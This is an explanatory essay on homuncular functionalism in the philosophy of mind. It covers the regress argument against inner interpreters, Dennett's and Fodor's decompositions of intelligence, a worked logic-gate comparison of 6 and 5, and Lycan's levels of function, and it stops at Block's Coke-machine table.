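# Homuncular functionalism: explaining intelligence by breaking it into simpler parts

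## The regress of inner interpreters

Homuncular functionalism is a view in the philosophy of mind that explains intelligence by treating the mind as a hierarchy of parts, in which each part does a simpler job than the system it belongs to and the parts at the bottom do jobs that need no intelligence. *Homunculus* is Latin for "little man". Here it means a part of a mind or machine that a theorist describes as if it were an agent with a task, such as recognising a face or comparing two sounds. The philosophers Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett, William Lycan and Robert Cummins developed the view from the late 1960s to the 1980s. Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, calls it the most familiar framework for explaining the mind as a part of nature, though she rejects it.

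Homuncular functionalism answers an old complaint that theorists of mind keep putting a little man in the head and crediting him with the very ability they set out to explain. Psychologists took this seriously as a problem in their own work. In a 1980 passage quoted in *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017), Allen Newell called banishing the homunculus "a major item on the agenda of cognitive psychology". He added that many models had kept the little man and renamed him the "executive".

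### Seeing by looking at a picture

Saying that something in the brain looks at an image doesn't explain how people see, because looking at an image is itself seeing. Suppose the explanation is that light enters the eye, the lens projects an image onto the retina, nerves carry signals to the brain, and something there looks at the image. The early steps are sound physiology, but the last step leaves us to explain how the thing in the brain sees, and nothing in the account helps us do that.

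Anthony Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, traces the appeal of the story to a comparison. We know what it is for a person to look at a picture on a wall, and we suppose that the mind is related to an image in the brain in the same way. Talk of the mind "encountering" an image explains nothing without this comparison, but if we rely on it, what needed explaining in the human being "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin". Kenny shows the problem by replacing the mental picture with a real one. Suppose I recognise a friend by checking her face against a picture in my mind. If I carried a photograph instead, I would still have to recognise that the photograph was of her. Stevan Harnad (1997), in *Re: The Homunculus Problem*, pointed out that the same problem arises with words, since carrying a sentence into the head for something there to hear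 and understand duplicates the problem of how people understand sentences.

Very good scientists have made this mistake. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out how light travels through the eye and found that the image on the retina is upside down, which raised the question of why we see the world the right way up. Geert Keil (2010), in *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluß* ("On the Homunculus Fallacy"), recounts how Kepler tormented himself looking for a second place in the eye where the rays cross and turn the image back. Keil argues that there was nothing to find, because the puzzle arises only if we assume that somebody sees the retinal image, and nobody stands behind the retina looking at it.

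Descartes came close to making this objection himself. He cut away the back of a real eye, set the eye in a piece of card, and saw the inverted image from behind. He also warned that the image's likeness to the object could not produce sight, since we would then need further eyes inside the brain. Yet on Kenny's reading, he later made the same error by explaining seeing as the soul meeting an image in the pineal gland.

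### The argument in numbered steps

The objection to the inner viewer is a regress argument. Let X be an ability that a person has, such as seeing, understanding a sentence or choosing sensibly.

1. A person has ability X because some part of the person interprets something inside: it looks at an image, reads a message or consults a rule.
2. Interpreting that inner thing takes ability X.
3. Whatever has ability X has it in the way that premise 1 describes, through an interpreting part of its own.
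4. Nobody contains an endless series of interpreters.

Premises 1 and 2 put a part with ability X inside the person. Premise 3 then puts an interpreter inside that part, premise 2 gives it ability X as well, and so on without end, which contradicts premise 4. At least one of the four premises must be rejected. Dropping premise 4 would be a poor solution. Nizami notes that an endless series might need infinite time or energy to register a single stimulus, and even if it did not, each interpreter would get its ability from the next one in, so nothing would ever explain the ability itself. *The Homunculus problem*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, compares this kind of explanation to a cake recipe that lists cake among the ingredients. A cook could follow that recipe by getting a cake from somewhere else, but premise 3 rules out any other source for ability X.

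The argument is useful mainly for sorting the positions in the debate by the premise each one rejects. Homuncular functionalists reject premise 2. They keep the inner interpreter but claim that its job takes less ability than the person's. Cummins also rejects premise 2, although the smaller abilities in his account need not belong to separate parts. Gilbert Ryle and Kenny attack premise 1, as do Peter Hacker and John Searle in their own ways. They hold that people see things and follow rules, and that nothing in a person's head literally does either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also does without premise 1, since he built robots in which no central part reads a model of the world. Many connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, doubt that the network contains any part with the interpreter's job. Figdor rejects premise 3. She argues that a part may have the same ability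 as the whole, provided that something other than a further interpreter helps explain the ability. Fodor is harder to place, because he helped devise the reply that rejects premise 2 but later doubted whether anyone could carry it through for general reasoning.

### Ryle on rules, Kenny on words

A regress of this kind can arise without pictures. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) finds one in a common idea about intelligent action, which he calls the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, to act intelligently is first to consider a proposition about what to do and then to put it into practice. The chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and the chess-player runs over the rules and tactical maxims before he moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* separate two claims here,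 that intelligence is an inner state of engaging with propositions and that a person acts intelligently only if such a state is present.

Ryle's main objection is that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent operation needed an earlier one, itself intelligently performed, "it would be a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle". The problem arises first in choosing a rule. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man knows thousands of maxims, yet a moral one occurs to him and a cooking recipe does not. On the view Ryle is attacking, if that selection was sensible, the hero must already have reflected on how to reflect. The problem arises again in applying the rule. A maxim is general and cannot cover every detail of a case, so applying it takes good sense, which is why a soldier can endorse all of Clausewitz's principles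 of strategy without being a shrewd general. A further maxim about applying maxims would raise the same difficulty.

The regress argument refutes the legend as Ryle states it, where a performance gets *all* its claim to intelligence from an earlier inner performance. It does not refute the observation that people often plan before they act, which Ryle accepts. It also does not refute someone who says that the inner step is not itself an intelligent performance, because then the chain stops after one link. Ryle has no argument in the chapter against such inner processes, and he was not much interested in them. His own view is that a person who acts intelligently does one thing, not two. The performance is intelligent because of the way the person carries it out, ready to catch slips, learn from them and improve on successes.

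Kenny gave the error about inner viewers its usual name in a 1971 paper, "The Homunculus Fallacy". He defined the fallacy as "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". Human-being predicates are words we use to describe people, such as "sees", "decides" and "remembers". Kenny drew on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, or of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. On this view, phrases like "asks questions" and "decodes signals" get their meaning from how we apply them to people, and the brain doesn't meet the conditions for using them.

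A fallacy is a bad argument, and misusing a word is not an argument. In a passage quoted in Keil's *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften* ("Homunculism in the Cognitive Sciences"), Kenny conceded that the misuse is "not strictly a fallacy" but said that it leads to one, the inference that what is true of a human being is true of the human being's brain. Keil doubts that anybody reasons like that. We know that cars can roll, but we aren't tempted to conclude that petrol tanks can. He suspects instead that theorists want to explain what people believe, want and perceive by processes that involve no believing or wanting, and slip back into using the old words as they try.

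Keil therefore recasts the charge as a diagnosis that a critic makes from outside. A theorist explains a person's mental achievement by a process inside the person, and describes that process with a verb that literally applies only to whole persons. To justify using the verb, the theorist would need something sufficiently like a person inside the person. No such thing exists, so the verb has nothing to apply to and the explanation is a sham. The charge is that the explanation would need a little man, even though the theorist usually does not believe in one.

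This diagnosis rests on a claim about meaning, that certain verbs apply only to whole persons, and does not involve a regress. Many cognitive scientists reject the claim as mere insistence on ordinary usage. Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett later built a critique on it under the name "mereological fallacy". In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they credit Kenny with making the point first. Keil thinks a critic can leave the question of meaning open and rely on the regress alone. That seems right. Because the two objections are separate, a reply to the regress does not automatically answer Kenny.

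### Endless explanations and empty ones

In the last scene of Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), the examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep. Figdor reads the joke as part of a seventeenth-century campaign in which defenders of mechanical explanation also rejected the original homunculi, the tiny preformed men that were supposed to explain how an embryo becomes an adult.

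The candidate's answer and the inner viewer are both bad explanations and easy to confuse, but they have different faults. The candidate's answer is empty, because it only repeats in Latinate words that opium makes people sleep, but it does not lead to a regress. The inner viewer is a more substantial proposal. It implies that a part of the brain receives images and does something with them, and an anatomist could look for that part. Its fault is that the original question comes back about the part, and then about the part's part. Dennett, who would become the best-known defender of homunculi, complained in 1969 that the little man in the brain served only "to postpone analysis". A theory can have both faults. If all we learn about the homunculus is that it does whatever the person does, each step inward is as empty as the dormitive virtue, and there is no last step. Figdor cautions that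 an explanation that leaves a good deal unexplained may just be unfinished, rather than empty or circular.

Ryle avoids the endless kind of explanation but comes close to the empty kind. He says that a skill is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass or the solubility of sugar. It is a standing fact about what a thing would do, not an inner event. If someone asks why a lump of sugar dissolved, the answer that sugar is soluble places the reason in the sugar and tells us what to expect of the next lump, but it does not explain how sugar dissolves. Ryle was analysing what we mean when we call people clever, so he did not need to explain how they manage it. A psychologist does, and therefore has to explain the disposition itself.

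### Functionalism and its vocabulary

The homuncular reply developed within functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Thirst, for instance, is the state that lack of water causes and that sends a person to the kitchen if they believe there is water there. Anything that plays the same role counts as the same state, whatever the system is made of, so an animal with a very different brain could be thirsty, and perhaps a machine could have beliefs. Functionalists therefore find Kenny's restriction arbitrary, because they see no reason to decide in advance that only a whole human being can fill the role.

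A *capacity* is something that a system can do under given conditions, such as adding numbers or parsing a sentence. A system can have a capacity without using it, just as glass can be brittle without ever breaking. Kenny distinguishes the possessor of a capacity from its vehicle, the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it. A car has the capacity to slow down, and its brake mechanism is the vehicle of that capacity. Similarly, he says, a human being has the capacity to think and remember, and the brain is the vehicle. Homuncular functionalists want to credit parts of the brain with capacities of their own, so they disagree with Kenny about what can possess a capacity.

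*Subpersonal* facts concern the parts of a person or system rather than the whole. "Anna recognised her cousin" states a fact about Anna as a whole, while "cells in Anna's retina absorbed light" states a subpersonal fact. An *intentional description* says what something believes, wants, represents or is trying to do ("intentional" is a technical term here and covers much more than acting on purpose). "Anna thinks the bus is late" is an intentional description of a person. A theorist posits a homunculus by giving an intentional description of something subpersonal.

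Keil observes that cognitive scientists rarely credit parts of the brain with wishes and beliefs outright, and prefer to speak of representing, computing, following rules and processing information. Critics reply that these words get their meaning from people who represent and compute, so using them still assumes an unexplained interpreter. Keil's example is David Marr, whose 1982 book founded the computational study of vision. Marr defined vision as "the process of discovering from images what is present in the world". Keil complains that Marr never says who does the discovering, and usually writes "the visual system" when a sentence needs a subject.

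Keil's test for such cases is that you cannot explain a capacity X just by finding a subsystem with that same capacity inside the system. Explaining seeing by a visual system that discovers what is present from images plainly fails this test, if seeing was supposed to be discovering what is present. But Marr also broke the process into stages. One of them turns the pattern of light on the retina into a description of its two-dimensional geometry, which is a much smaller accomplishment than seeing a room. As Keil words it, the test rules out only a subsystem with the same capacity, so it leaves open whether an interpreter with a smaller task is any less of a problem.

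## Attneave, Fodor and Dennett: replacing one clever agent with many simpler ones

In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave published a short paper, "In Defense of Homunculi", which was the first well-known defence of an interpreter with a smaller task. The paper starts from the point that a homunculus, if there is one, has to consist of neurons like everything else in the brain. In passages that Nizami quotes, Attneave argued that a regress follows "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If the eye and the nerves behind it have already picked out edges and colours, the homunculus does less than the person does, and talking about it is just a crude way of sorting the brain's functions into two groups. Attneave also allowed a smaller homunculus inside the first one, and a smaller one inside that, provided that each lacked some functions of the one containing it.

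He also suggested where the series might stop. He proposed that for any given behaviour, at least one neuron "decides" (his quotation marks) whether to start it, based on activity in receptors and other neurons. A brain might contain as many of these tiny homunculi as it has coherent patterns of behaviour.

Nizami thinks none of this works. He reads the nested homunculi as controllers and argues that nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities, so the inner ones would have no less to do than the outer ones. He adds that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, so homunculi made of neurons cannot sit inside one another. Both objections seem to me to misread the proposal. Attneave's condition was that the responsibilities differ from one homunculus to the next. And a homunculus can contain a smaller one without any neuron sitting inside another, just as an army division contains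 battalions without any soldier standing inside another. Nizami discusses the army case himself, but insists that homunculi must be physically nested.

Attneave's proposal has a different gap, because a homunculus that does less may still need just as much intelligence. If a person lost their eyesight, memory and motor control and kept only good judgement, what remained would do far less than a whole person but be just as hard to explain. So moving some work out of the homunculus isn't enough unless the remaining work also gets easier.

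### The little man with a library

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968) used a story about shoelaces to defend the idea that people's behaviour depends on knowledge they often cannot put into words. Stich and Nichols call his paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this way of explaining behaviour.

In Fodor's story, a little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you act on the intention to tie your shoes, he fetches a volume entitled *Tying One's Shoes*. It tells him to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, cross it over the right free end, and so on. When he reads an instruction, he pushes a button on a control panel. Grasping a shoelace is itself complicated, so Fodor adds a shop foreman who supervises the grasping, much as the little man supervises the whole job but on a smaller scale.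 Under the foreman are "wage slaves", who do tasks such as searching the inputs for traces of shoelace or flexing the fingers of the left hand.

The obvious objection is that this explains tying shoes by appealing to someone who can already follow a manual on tying shoes. Fodor replied that the manual provides the explanation. The little man was only a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the manual's information. Fodor said he knew of no correct theory of those faculties, and he thought that giving their work to little men made this ignorance explicit. In a finished theory, as Figdor quotes him, the instructions would make "no reference to unanalyzed psychological processes".

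I think Fodor is right that the manual explains something. It breaks the task into ordered steps, so unlike a dormitive virtue, it lets us predict where someone who has lost a single step will go wrong. But the little man still has to find the right volume and understand it, and Ryle found his regress in those same two tasks of choosing a rule and applying it.

Fodor did deal with one version of Ryle's regress. Suppose that the instructions for speaking Latin were different from the instructions for speaking it *well*. We would then need further instructions for speaking Latin well well, and so on for ever. Fodor replied that speaking Latin and speaking it well are the same activity, which some people do better than others. This stops the regress of instructions, but it doesn't explain how the little man reads the instructions he has. To explain that, Fodor only added more little men with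 smaller jobs and promised that the theory would eventually do without them.

### Taking out a loan

Daniel Dennett treated that promise as a debt. In *Brainstorms*, a collection of essays first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) argues that a theorist "takes out a loan of intelligence" whenever he calls some event in the brain a signal, a message or a command. A message does nothing unless something can understand it, so the theorist has assumed a reader. He repays the loan by finding that reader and explaining how it works without assuming any intelligence. Until he does, the theory relies on a part intelligent enough to understand messages, so it hasn't explained what makes anything intelligent.

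The loan image comes from the opening essay, "Intentional Systems", where Dennett uses it to explain his disagreement with the behaviourists. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine wanted to keep intentional descriptions out of science. Dennett compares this to a rule against running any deficit. He says Quine feared that nobody could repay the loans, while Skinner thought that what theorists borrowed was worthless because an intentional explanation can fit any behaviour.

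Dennett answers Skinner by predicting that if a thousand American mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. Anyone can test this prediction, so it isn't empty, and it follows just from assuming that mathematicians can work out the answer and want to get it right. But it is no use as psychology, because it takes intelligence for granted. It would hold equally well for any Martians we could talk to, whatever was going on inside them. Dennett concludes that theorists may assume intelligence provisionally, as long as they keep track of where they have assumed it and still need to explain it. Intentional words help them do this, since each one marks a place where the theory may be relying on a homunculus.

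### Dividing the work

Dennett gives the method of repayment in a second essay, *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974), which the collection reprints. The law of effect is the behaviourist principle that people and animals repeat actions that bring them rewards. Dennett begins with how the other social sciences rely on psychology to explain intelligence. An economist, for example, can explain the law of supply and demand by assuming buyers and sellers who know what they want and aren't fools, and leave psychologists to explain how there come to be such people. Psychologists can't pass the question on. They must explain intelligence without appealing to an intelligent Creator or, in Dennett's words, "putting clever homunculi at the control panels of the nervous system". His model for such a theory is natural selection, which explains why living things are so well designed without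 assuming a designer.

Dennett takes his method from artificial intelligence as programmers practised it in the 1970s. The programmer starts with a task described in intentional terms, such as getting a computer to understand questions in English. She splits it into smaller tasks, still described in intentional terms, such as recognising that something is a question, telling subjects from predicates, and ignoring irrelevant ways to parse the sentence. Each box on her flow chart names a job without saying how it is done, which amounts to saying that a little man in the box will do it. She then draws another flow chart inside each box, with smaller boxes and less clever little men. After enough rounds, the remaining jobs are adding, subtracting, or picking the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. If the program runs, Dennett says, she has accounted for all the intelligence she assumed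 along the way.

Dennett had changed his mind about committees. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he complained that the little man only postpones analysis, and he also scorned theories that replaced the little man with a committee. In *Brainstorms* he calls that scorn "a big mistake", because a committee is how a theorist can explain the intelligence he had assumed. He recommends starting from the top partly because he thinks starting from the bottom is hopeless. In a passage that Gessell and De Brigard (2018) quote in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, he says that the brain has too many synapses and nerve impulses, interacting in ways too complex to study, for anyone to build up from them to thought.

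Replacing a clever agent with a committee helps explain intelligence only if the members are less clever than the agent. Dennett's example of dividing up an inventor shows how this can go wrong. The poet Paul Valéry said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to recognise which are good. Dennett points out that programmers had arrived at the same division, which they called generate-and-test. One part of the program produces candidate solutions and another accepts or rejects them. But Valéry also said that genius lies mostly in the one who chooses. If he was right, splitting the inventor leaves most of the genius in one half, and we have explained very little. The division becomes an explanation when the tester works by checking each candidate against stored criteria, which takes much less intelligence than recognising a good idea. Cummins later proposed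 ways of measuring how much a step like this explains.

### Hume's problem

Dennett thought that this method had "broken the back" of an argument that had troubled philosophers for two centuries, which he called Hume's problem after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. According to this argument, psychologists cannot explain complicated human behaviour without internal representations, such as ideas, images or maps in the mind. But a representation needs a user, just as a map is a map only for someone who can read it, and a user needs beliefs, goals and some understanding. So every theory with internal representations needs a homunculus to use them. Since every theory with a homunculus leads to a regress or a circle, psychology would be impossible.

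Hume had recognized this difficulty. He refused to posit an inner self that looks over its ideas, so he had to get the ideas to "think for themselves", as Dennett puts it. Each idea was supposed to bring up the next by association, with nobody in charge. Dennett says this didn't work and couldn't have. The problem, then, is to explain how representations could in some sense understand themselves.

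His solution depends on a trade-off that programmers had noticed. The less work has gone into a representation, the cleverer its user has to be. You can't use a street map unless you can find yourself on it and plan a route, but you can follow a list of directions like "left, left, right" if you can tell left from right, because somebody has already done the planning. Earlier parts of a program can do this kind of work for later ones by turning something raw, like the pattern of light on a retina, into something a simpler user can handle. No single representation becomes completely self-understanding, but each user along the way can be simple, and the simplest are machines. This is the sense in which Dennett says that a computer's data structures understand themselves.

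A list of directions, unlike a map, is useless if you start from the wrong corner. Dennett also says that parts with simple users and pre-digested messages lose versatility, and he illustrates the loss with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving coloured blocks around an imaginary table. When someone asked SHRDLU why it had moved a block, and kept asking why after each reply, its last answer was "Because you asked me to." Winograd had stored that whole sentence for such occasions. The program could not have told a request from an order, even though its answer sounds like it came from someone who understands requests.

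A critic could say that data structures aren't real representations, since they are so unlike maps and sentences. Dennett replies that if programs work using "pseudo-representations", perhaps minds could too, so the premise that psychology needs real ones is no longer obvious. This is a good reply to the argument as he sets it out, because the argument fails whether or not data structures count as real representations. But the reply doesn't explain what *real* representation is, and anyone who thinks that human thought plainly has it will want an explanation.

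### What a good decomposition has to do

Figdor gives the clearest short statement of what homuncular functionalism requires. To explain a cognitive capacity in this way,

1. the capacities of the parts must be distinct from the capacity of the whole;
2. the capacities of the parts must be simpler than the capacity of the whole;
3. the analysis must continue until it reaches parts whose capacities are not cognitive at all.

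The inner viewer fails the requirement of distinctness, because its job is seeing. Dennett calls homunculi bogeymen only if they "duplicate entire the talents they are rung in to explain". Valéry's chooser has a different job from inventing as a whole, but that job may be no simpler. Simplicity already guarantees distinctness, since nothing is simpler than itself. Listing the two requirements separately still helps, because a repeated capacity is easier to spot than a different one that is no simpler.

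An analysis can break intelligence into ever simpler parts without ever ending. If each homunculus needs half the intelligence of the one before, there is no last step, just as you can keep halving a length without reaching zero. A series can also stop too soon, at a part that is simpler than the person but still has to understand something. The analysis must therefore meet a separate requirement, that it end in non-cognitive parts.

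We also need some way to tell when a job requires no intelligence. Dennett takes one from Church's thesis, a principle about computation that mathematicians accept but cannot prove. It implies that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out any procedure that a person can carry out by following explicit steps without insight. A job that needs no intelligence is one that "any fool can do", so by the thesis a machine should be able to do it. Dennett concludes that if we avoid explaining intelligence by intelligence, we don't need a separate requirement that the simplest parts be mechanical. But the fact that a machine can do a job doesn't show that the job needs no explanation. A computer can play chess, but a theorist still can't leave a box marked "plays chess" unexplained.

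### Picking the larger of 6 and 5

Dennett stops at the homunculus who picks the larger of two numbers, because a machine can do that job. Breaking the job into its simplest steps shows what happens to the intelligence. Suppose the numbers are 6 and 5.

At the first level, one little man receives the two numbers and returns the larger. This takes little understanding, but he still has to know what the numerals stand for and what "larger" means.

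The numbers can also be written in binary, where the three columns stand for fours, twos and ones. Six is 110, or 4 + 2 + 0, and five is 101, or 4 + 0 + 1. A clerk who has never heard of numbers can now pick the larger one. He starts at the left, moves one column to the right as long as the two marks in a column are the same, and chooses the row with the 1 at the first column where they differ. Both rows have a 1 in the fours column, so he moves on. In the twos column 110 has a 1 and 101 has a 0, so he chooses 110 and stops without looking at the ones column, where 101 has the 1.

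The rule works because a 1 in any column is worth more than all the columns to its right put together (4 is more than 2 + 1). The clerk can follow the rule without knowing this, though he still needs to understand the rule, tell matching marks from different ones, and keep his place.

Logic gates can replace him. A logic gate is a device whose inputs and output are each either on (1) or off (0). An AND gate is on when all its inputs are on, an OR gate is on when at least one input is on, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. In each column, the first number wins if its digit is 1 AND the other digit is NOT 1. The column is tied if neither number wins.

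| Column | Digit of 6 | Digit of 5 | Does 6 win? | Is it a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number is larger if it wins the fours, OR if the fours are tied AND it wins the twos, OR if the fours and the twos are both tied AND it wins the ones. With the values in the table, that comes to

0 OR (1 AND 1) OR (1 AND 0 AND 0) = 1,

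so 6 is larger. If we swap the numbers round and put 5 first, the same gates give

0 OR (1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 0 AND 1) = 0,

so 5 is not larger than 6. A few more gates can use this result to do the picking: they pass on the digits of the first number if the result is 1 and the digits of the second if it is 0.

The gates don't need the clerk's memory for his place, because they deal with all the columns together, or his grasp of the rule, because the wiring gives the left-hand columns priority. If we still want to talk about homunculi, each gate contains one, who says yes or no depending on what he hears from his neighbours. These are close to Dennett's stupidest homunculi, who only have to remember whether to say yes or no when asked.

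The last step replaces the gates with switches. In a relay, current flowing through a coil turns it into a magnet, which pulls a switch open or closed. Two switches one after the other on a wire make an AND gate, since current gets through only if both are closed. Two switches side by side make an OR gate. A NOT gate is a switch that a spring holds closed until the coil pulls it open. None of these parts has to recognise a 1 or understand a question, and physics explains why the magnet pulls the iron when current flows.

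The list omits two pieces of intelligence because they were outside the circuit. First, an engineer had to know that 4 is more than 2 + 1 to wire the circuit correctly, though it runs without her once it is built. In living things, Dennett gives her job to natural selection and learning. Second, somebody has to decide that these wires stand for 6 and those for 5. The current takes the same path whether or not anybody reads it that way. Whether the circuit is really comparing *numbers* when nobody does is a harder question, and Searle would say that it is not.

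### What a working machine proves

The circuit is a counterexample to the regress argument's second premise, that interpreting the inner thing requires the same ability we set out to explain. The clerk interprets rows of marks without knowing what a number is, and the gates do his job without understanding anything. Nizami holds that Attneave and Dennett fail because they try to reduce intentional descriptions to non-intentional ones. But the reduction succeeds for this one small task, unless we insist that the task was never really intentional.

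Dennett says that if a program works, we can be certain that its designer has discharged all the homunculi. He is right about what is inside the machine, since a program with an unexplained little man in it would not run. But a program can run without having the capacity its designer names. SHRDLU ran, but Winograd wrote its reply "Because you asked me to". ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, also ran, and by Dennett's account it was almost entirely stock phrases and tricks with word order. Before we count a working program as an explanation of understanding, we have to check that it understands, or at least that it can do what people who understand can do. Dennett makes a more careful claim in a footnote, where he says that a successful program proves that "a particular sort of capacity" is one that a mechanism could have.

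A working program also doesn't show how people do the same thing. Somebody comparing 6 with 5 probably doesn't convert them to binary. Dennett warns against assuming that every solution needs what one solution needs, and his deliberately silly example is announcing that brains use the programming language LISP. He describes the psychological realism of most AI programs as "skin deep", because only the top few levels of the program are meant to match anything in a person. Gessell and De Brigard explain that Dennett also thinks two people can share a belief even if quite different processes are responsible for it. If that is right, a successful analysis of one believer may not fit another.

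In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still calls the general approach "basically right", although he had changed his mind about whether neurons were simple enough to be the last homunculi. In 1978 he claimed that AI had solved "simple cases" of Hume's problem in very restricted systems, and added that nobody had shown AI's way to be the only way. He also listed the danger of building something for an artificially small part of a task with no plausible way to enlarge it. His own example, the comparing circuit, illustrates this danger well. Adding columns lets it compare longer numbers, but won't help it judge which of two job offers is better, because somebody first has to work out what to compare.

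## Lycan: a mind made of many levels of functional parts

A theorist can use Dennett's method to explain what an intelligent system does without saying what a belief or a pain is. William Lycan used it to explain both, first in *Form, function and feel* (1981) and then at length in *Consciousness* (1987), where he called his theory homuncular functionalism. On his view, being in a mental state is having a subsystem that is doing its job. Suppose one subsystem has the job of registering damage to your body. When you burn your hand, it enters a state that makes other parts pull the hand back, fix your attention on it and produce a yelp. Lycan claims that being in pain *is* having that subsystem in that state, within a system organised in that way.

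The method alone doesn't commit anyone to this. A biologist might explain how a flock turns by describing what each bird does, and still doubt that "the flock's decision" names anything real. Lycan had no such doubt about the mind. According to Gregory Johnson's *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (2009), Lycan pictured the organism as an "institution", with psychological capacities one level below the top, like the departments of a company. In a 1991 reply to connectionists, quoted by Figdor, Lycan described the staff as a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person.

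### A face recogniser on five levels

Lycan invented an example to show how the levels fit together, and Johnson retells it. The task is to name a person from their face. The program starts when the input is a face seen from the left, the right or the front. A viewpoint locator identifies the view, and an analyser encodes the features that matter for that view. A librarian compares the code with codes in memory. If it finds a match, it reads the stored code's identification tag and passes the tag to a public relations officer, which gets a speech routine to say the name.

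Each of these parts has parts of its own. The analyser might consist of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which turns each square of the grid into binary code. The scanner might consist of a light meter and a device that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter works because it contains chemicals that react to light.

| Part | What it does | What it consists of |
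|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Names a person from their face | Viewpoint locator, analyser, librarian, public relations officer, speech routine |
| Analyser | Encodes the features of the face | Projector and scanner |
| Scanner | Turns each square into binary code | Light meter and a device that reports 0 or 1 |
| Light meter | Measures how dark a square is | Light-sensitive chemicals and other components |
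| Light-sensitive chemicals | React to light | Molecules |

The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has a function, which we can explain by its own parts. Lycan concludes that the distinction between function and structure depends on the level we are considering. What we call function at one level is part of the structure of whatever is at the level above.

Lycan's example follows only the easiest branch of the hierarchy to the bottom. He breaks the analyser into parts but leaves the librarian whole, and the librarian has the harder job. Two views of the same face almost never produce exactly the same code, so the librarian has to determine which differences matter. The program also starts only when the input is a face, so something must already have distinguished faces from everything else. This doesn't refute Lycan, who never offered the example as a theory of how people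 recognise faces. But the example only shows how to describe a hierarchy that reaches chemistry, not that all the intelligence in face recognition can be discharged within it.

### More levels than software and hardware

Functionalists often explained their view by comparing the mind to a program and the brain to the computer that runs it. Lycan objected that this comparison allows for only two levels, when even computers have more. A programmer counts an AND gate as hardware, but for an engineer who has to build one from relays or transistors, "AND gate" names a function that many different devices could perform. Similarly, a psychologist may treat neurons as hardware, but "neuron" partly describes what a cell does, and a cell biologist explains how the cell's membrane and proteins do it.

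If Lycan is right, functionalism is much closer to the identity theory, which it was supposed to replace. The identity theory says that mental states are brain states. Someone who identifies pain with a pattern of activity in certain neurons is also identifying it with a functional state, at a low level. Lycan thought it "implausible" that all mental states belong at that level, but his disagreement with identity theorists is now about which levels mental states belong to.

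This matters for a dilemma that Ned Block raised against every kind of functionalism in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). A theory is too *liberal* if it implies that mindless things have minds, and *chauvinist* if it implies that some creatures with minds lack them. If we define pain only by very general causes and effects, a simple machine with artificial skin and a tape-recorded "ouch" will count as being in pain. If we add details of human psychology to exclude the machine, we may also exclude Martians who feel pain but work differently inside. Block argued that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. With many levels to choose from, Lycan can look for one specific enough to exclude the machine and general enough to include the Martians. But the fact that there are intermediate levels doesn't show that any of them gives the right answer in every case.

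Johnson objects that Lycan confuses the relation between a whole and its parts with the relation between different descriptions of one thing. Atoms make up molecules, and molecules make up a cell, so these are different things on different levels. But a segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one thing under three descriptions, so the gene is not a part of the carrier. Johnson thinks that psychological capacities are like the carrier. We can analyse face recognition into smaller capacities, and we can divide a brain into cells, but to get from the capacities to the cells we have to identify which cells perform them, rather than divide the capacities further.

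He argues partly that a psychological capacity has no "stuff" of its own besides neurons and their activities, but this proves too much, because a heart has no stuff of its own besides its cells and is still an organ on a level above them. His better point is that anatomists have found the heart, whereas Lycan hadn't found a physical device in the brain that is the face recogniser. Lycan's levels of mind are levels of nature only if such parts exist, and we can't use a flow chart to find out whether they do.

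### What the parts are for

Lycan required the parts of a mind to have functions in the teleological sense, meaning that each part is *for* something. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but it is for pumping, since animals have hearts because earlier hearts kept blood moving. On Johnson's reading, Lycan took natural selection to give the parts of a mind their purposes. He also held that purpose comes in degrees. A face recogniser is plainly for something, a light meter is a little less plainly for something, and we would normally describe a light-sensitive chemical just by how it reacts.

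One advantage of this requirement is that it lets us describe a part as failing. If someone can no longer recognise faces after a stroke, we want to say that a part of them has stopped doing its job. If a part's job were defined only by what it now causes, the damaged part would instead have a different job, or none.

Lycan's main reason was that a system might match the organisation of a mind by accident. Machine functionalism, the simplest form of functionalism, identifies mental states with the states in a machine table. The table lists what a system does and which state it enters next for every combination of state and input. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

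| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

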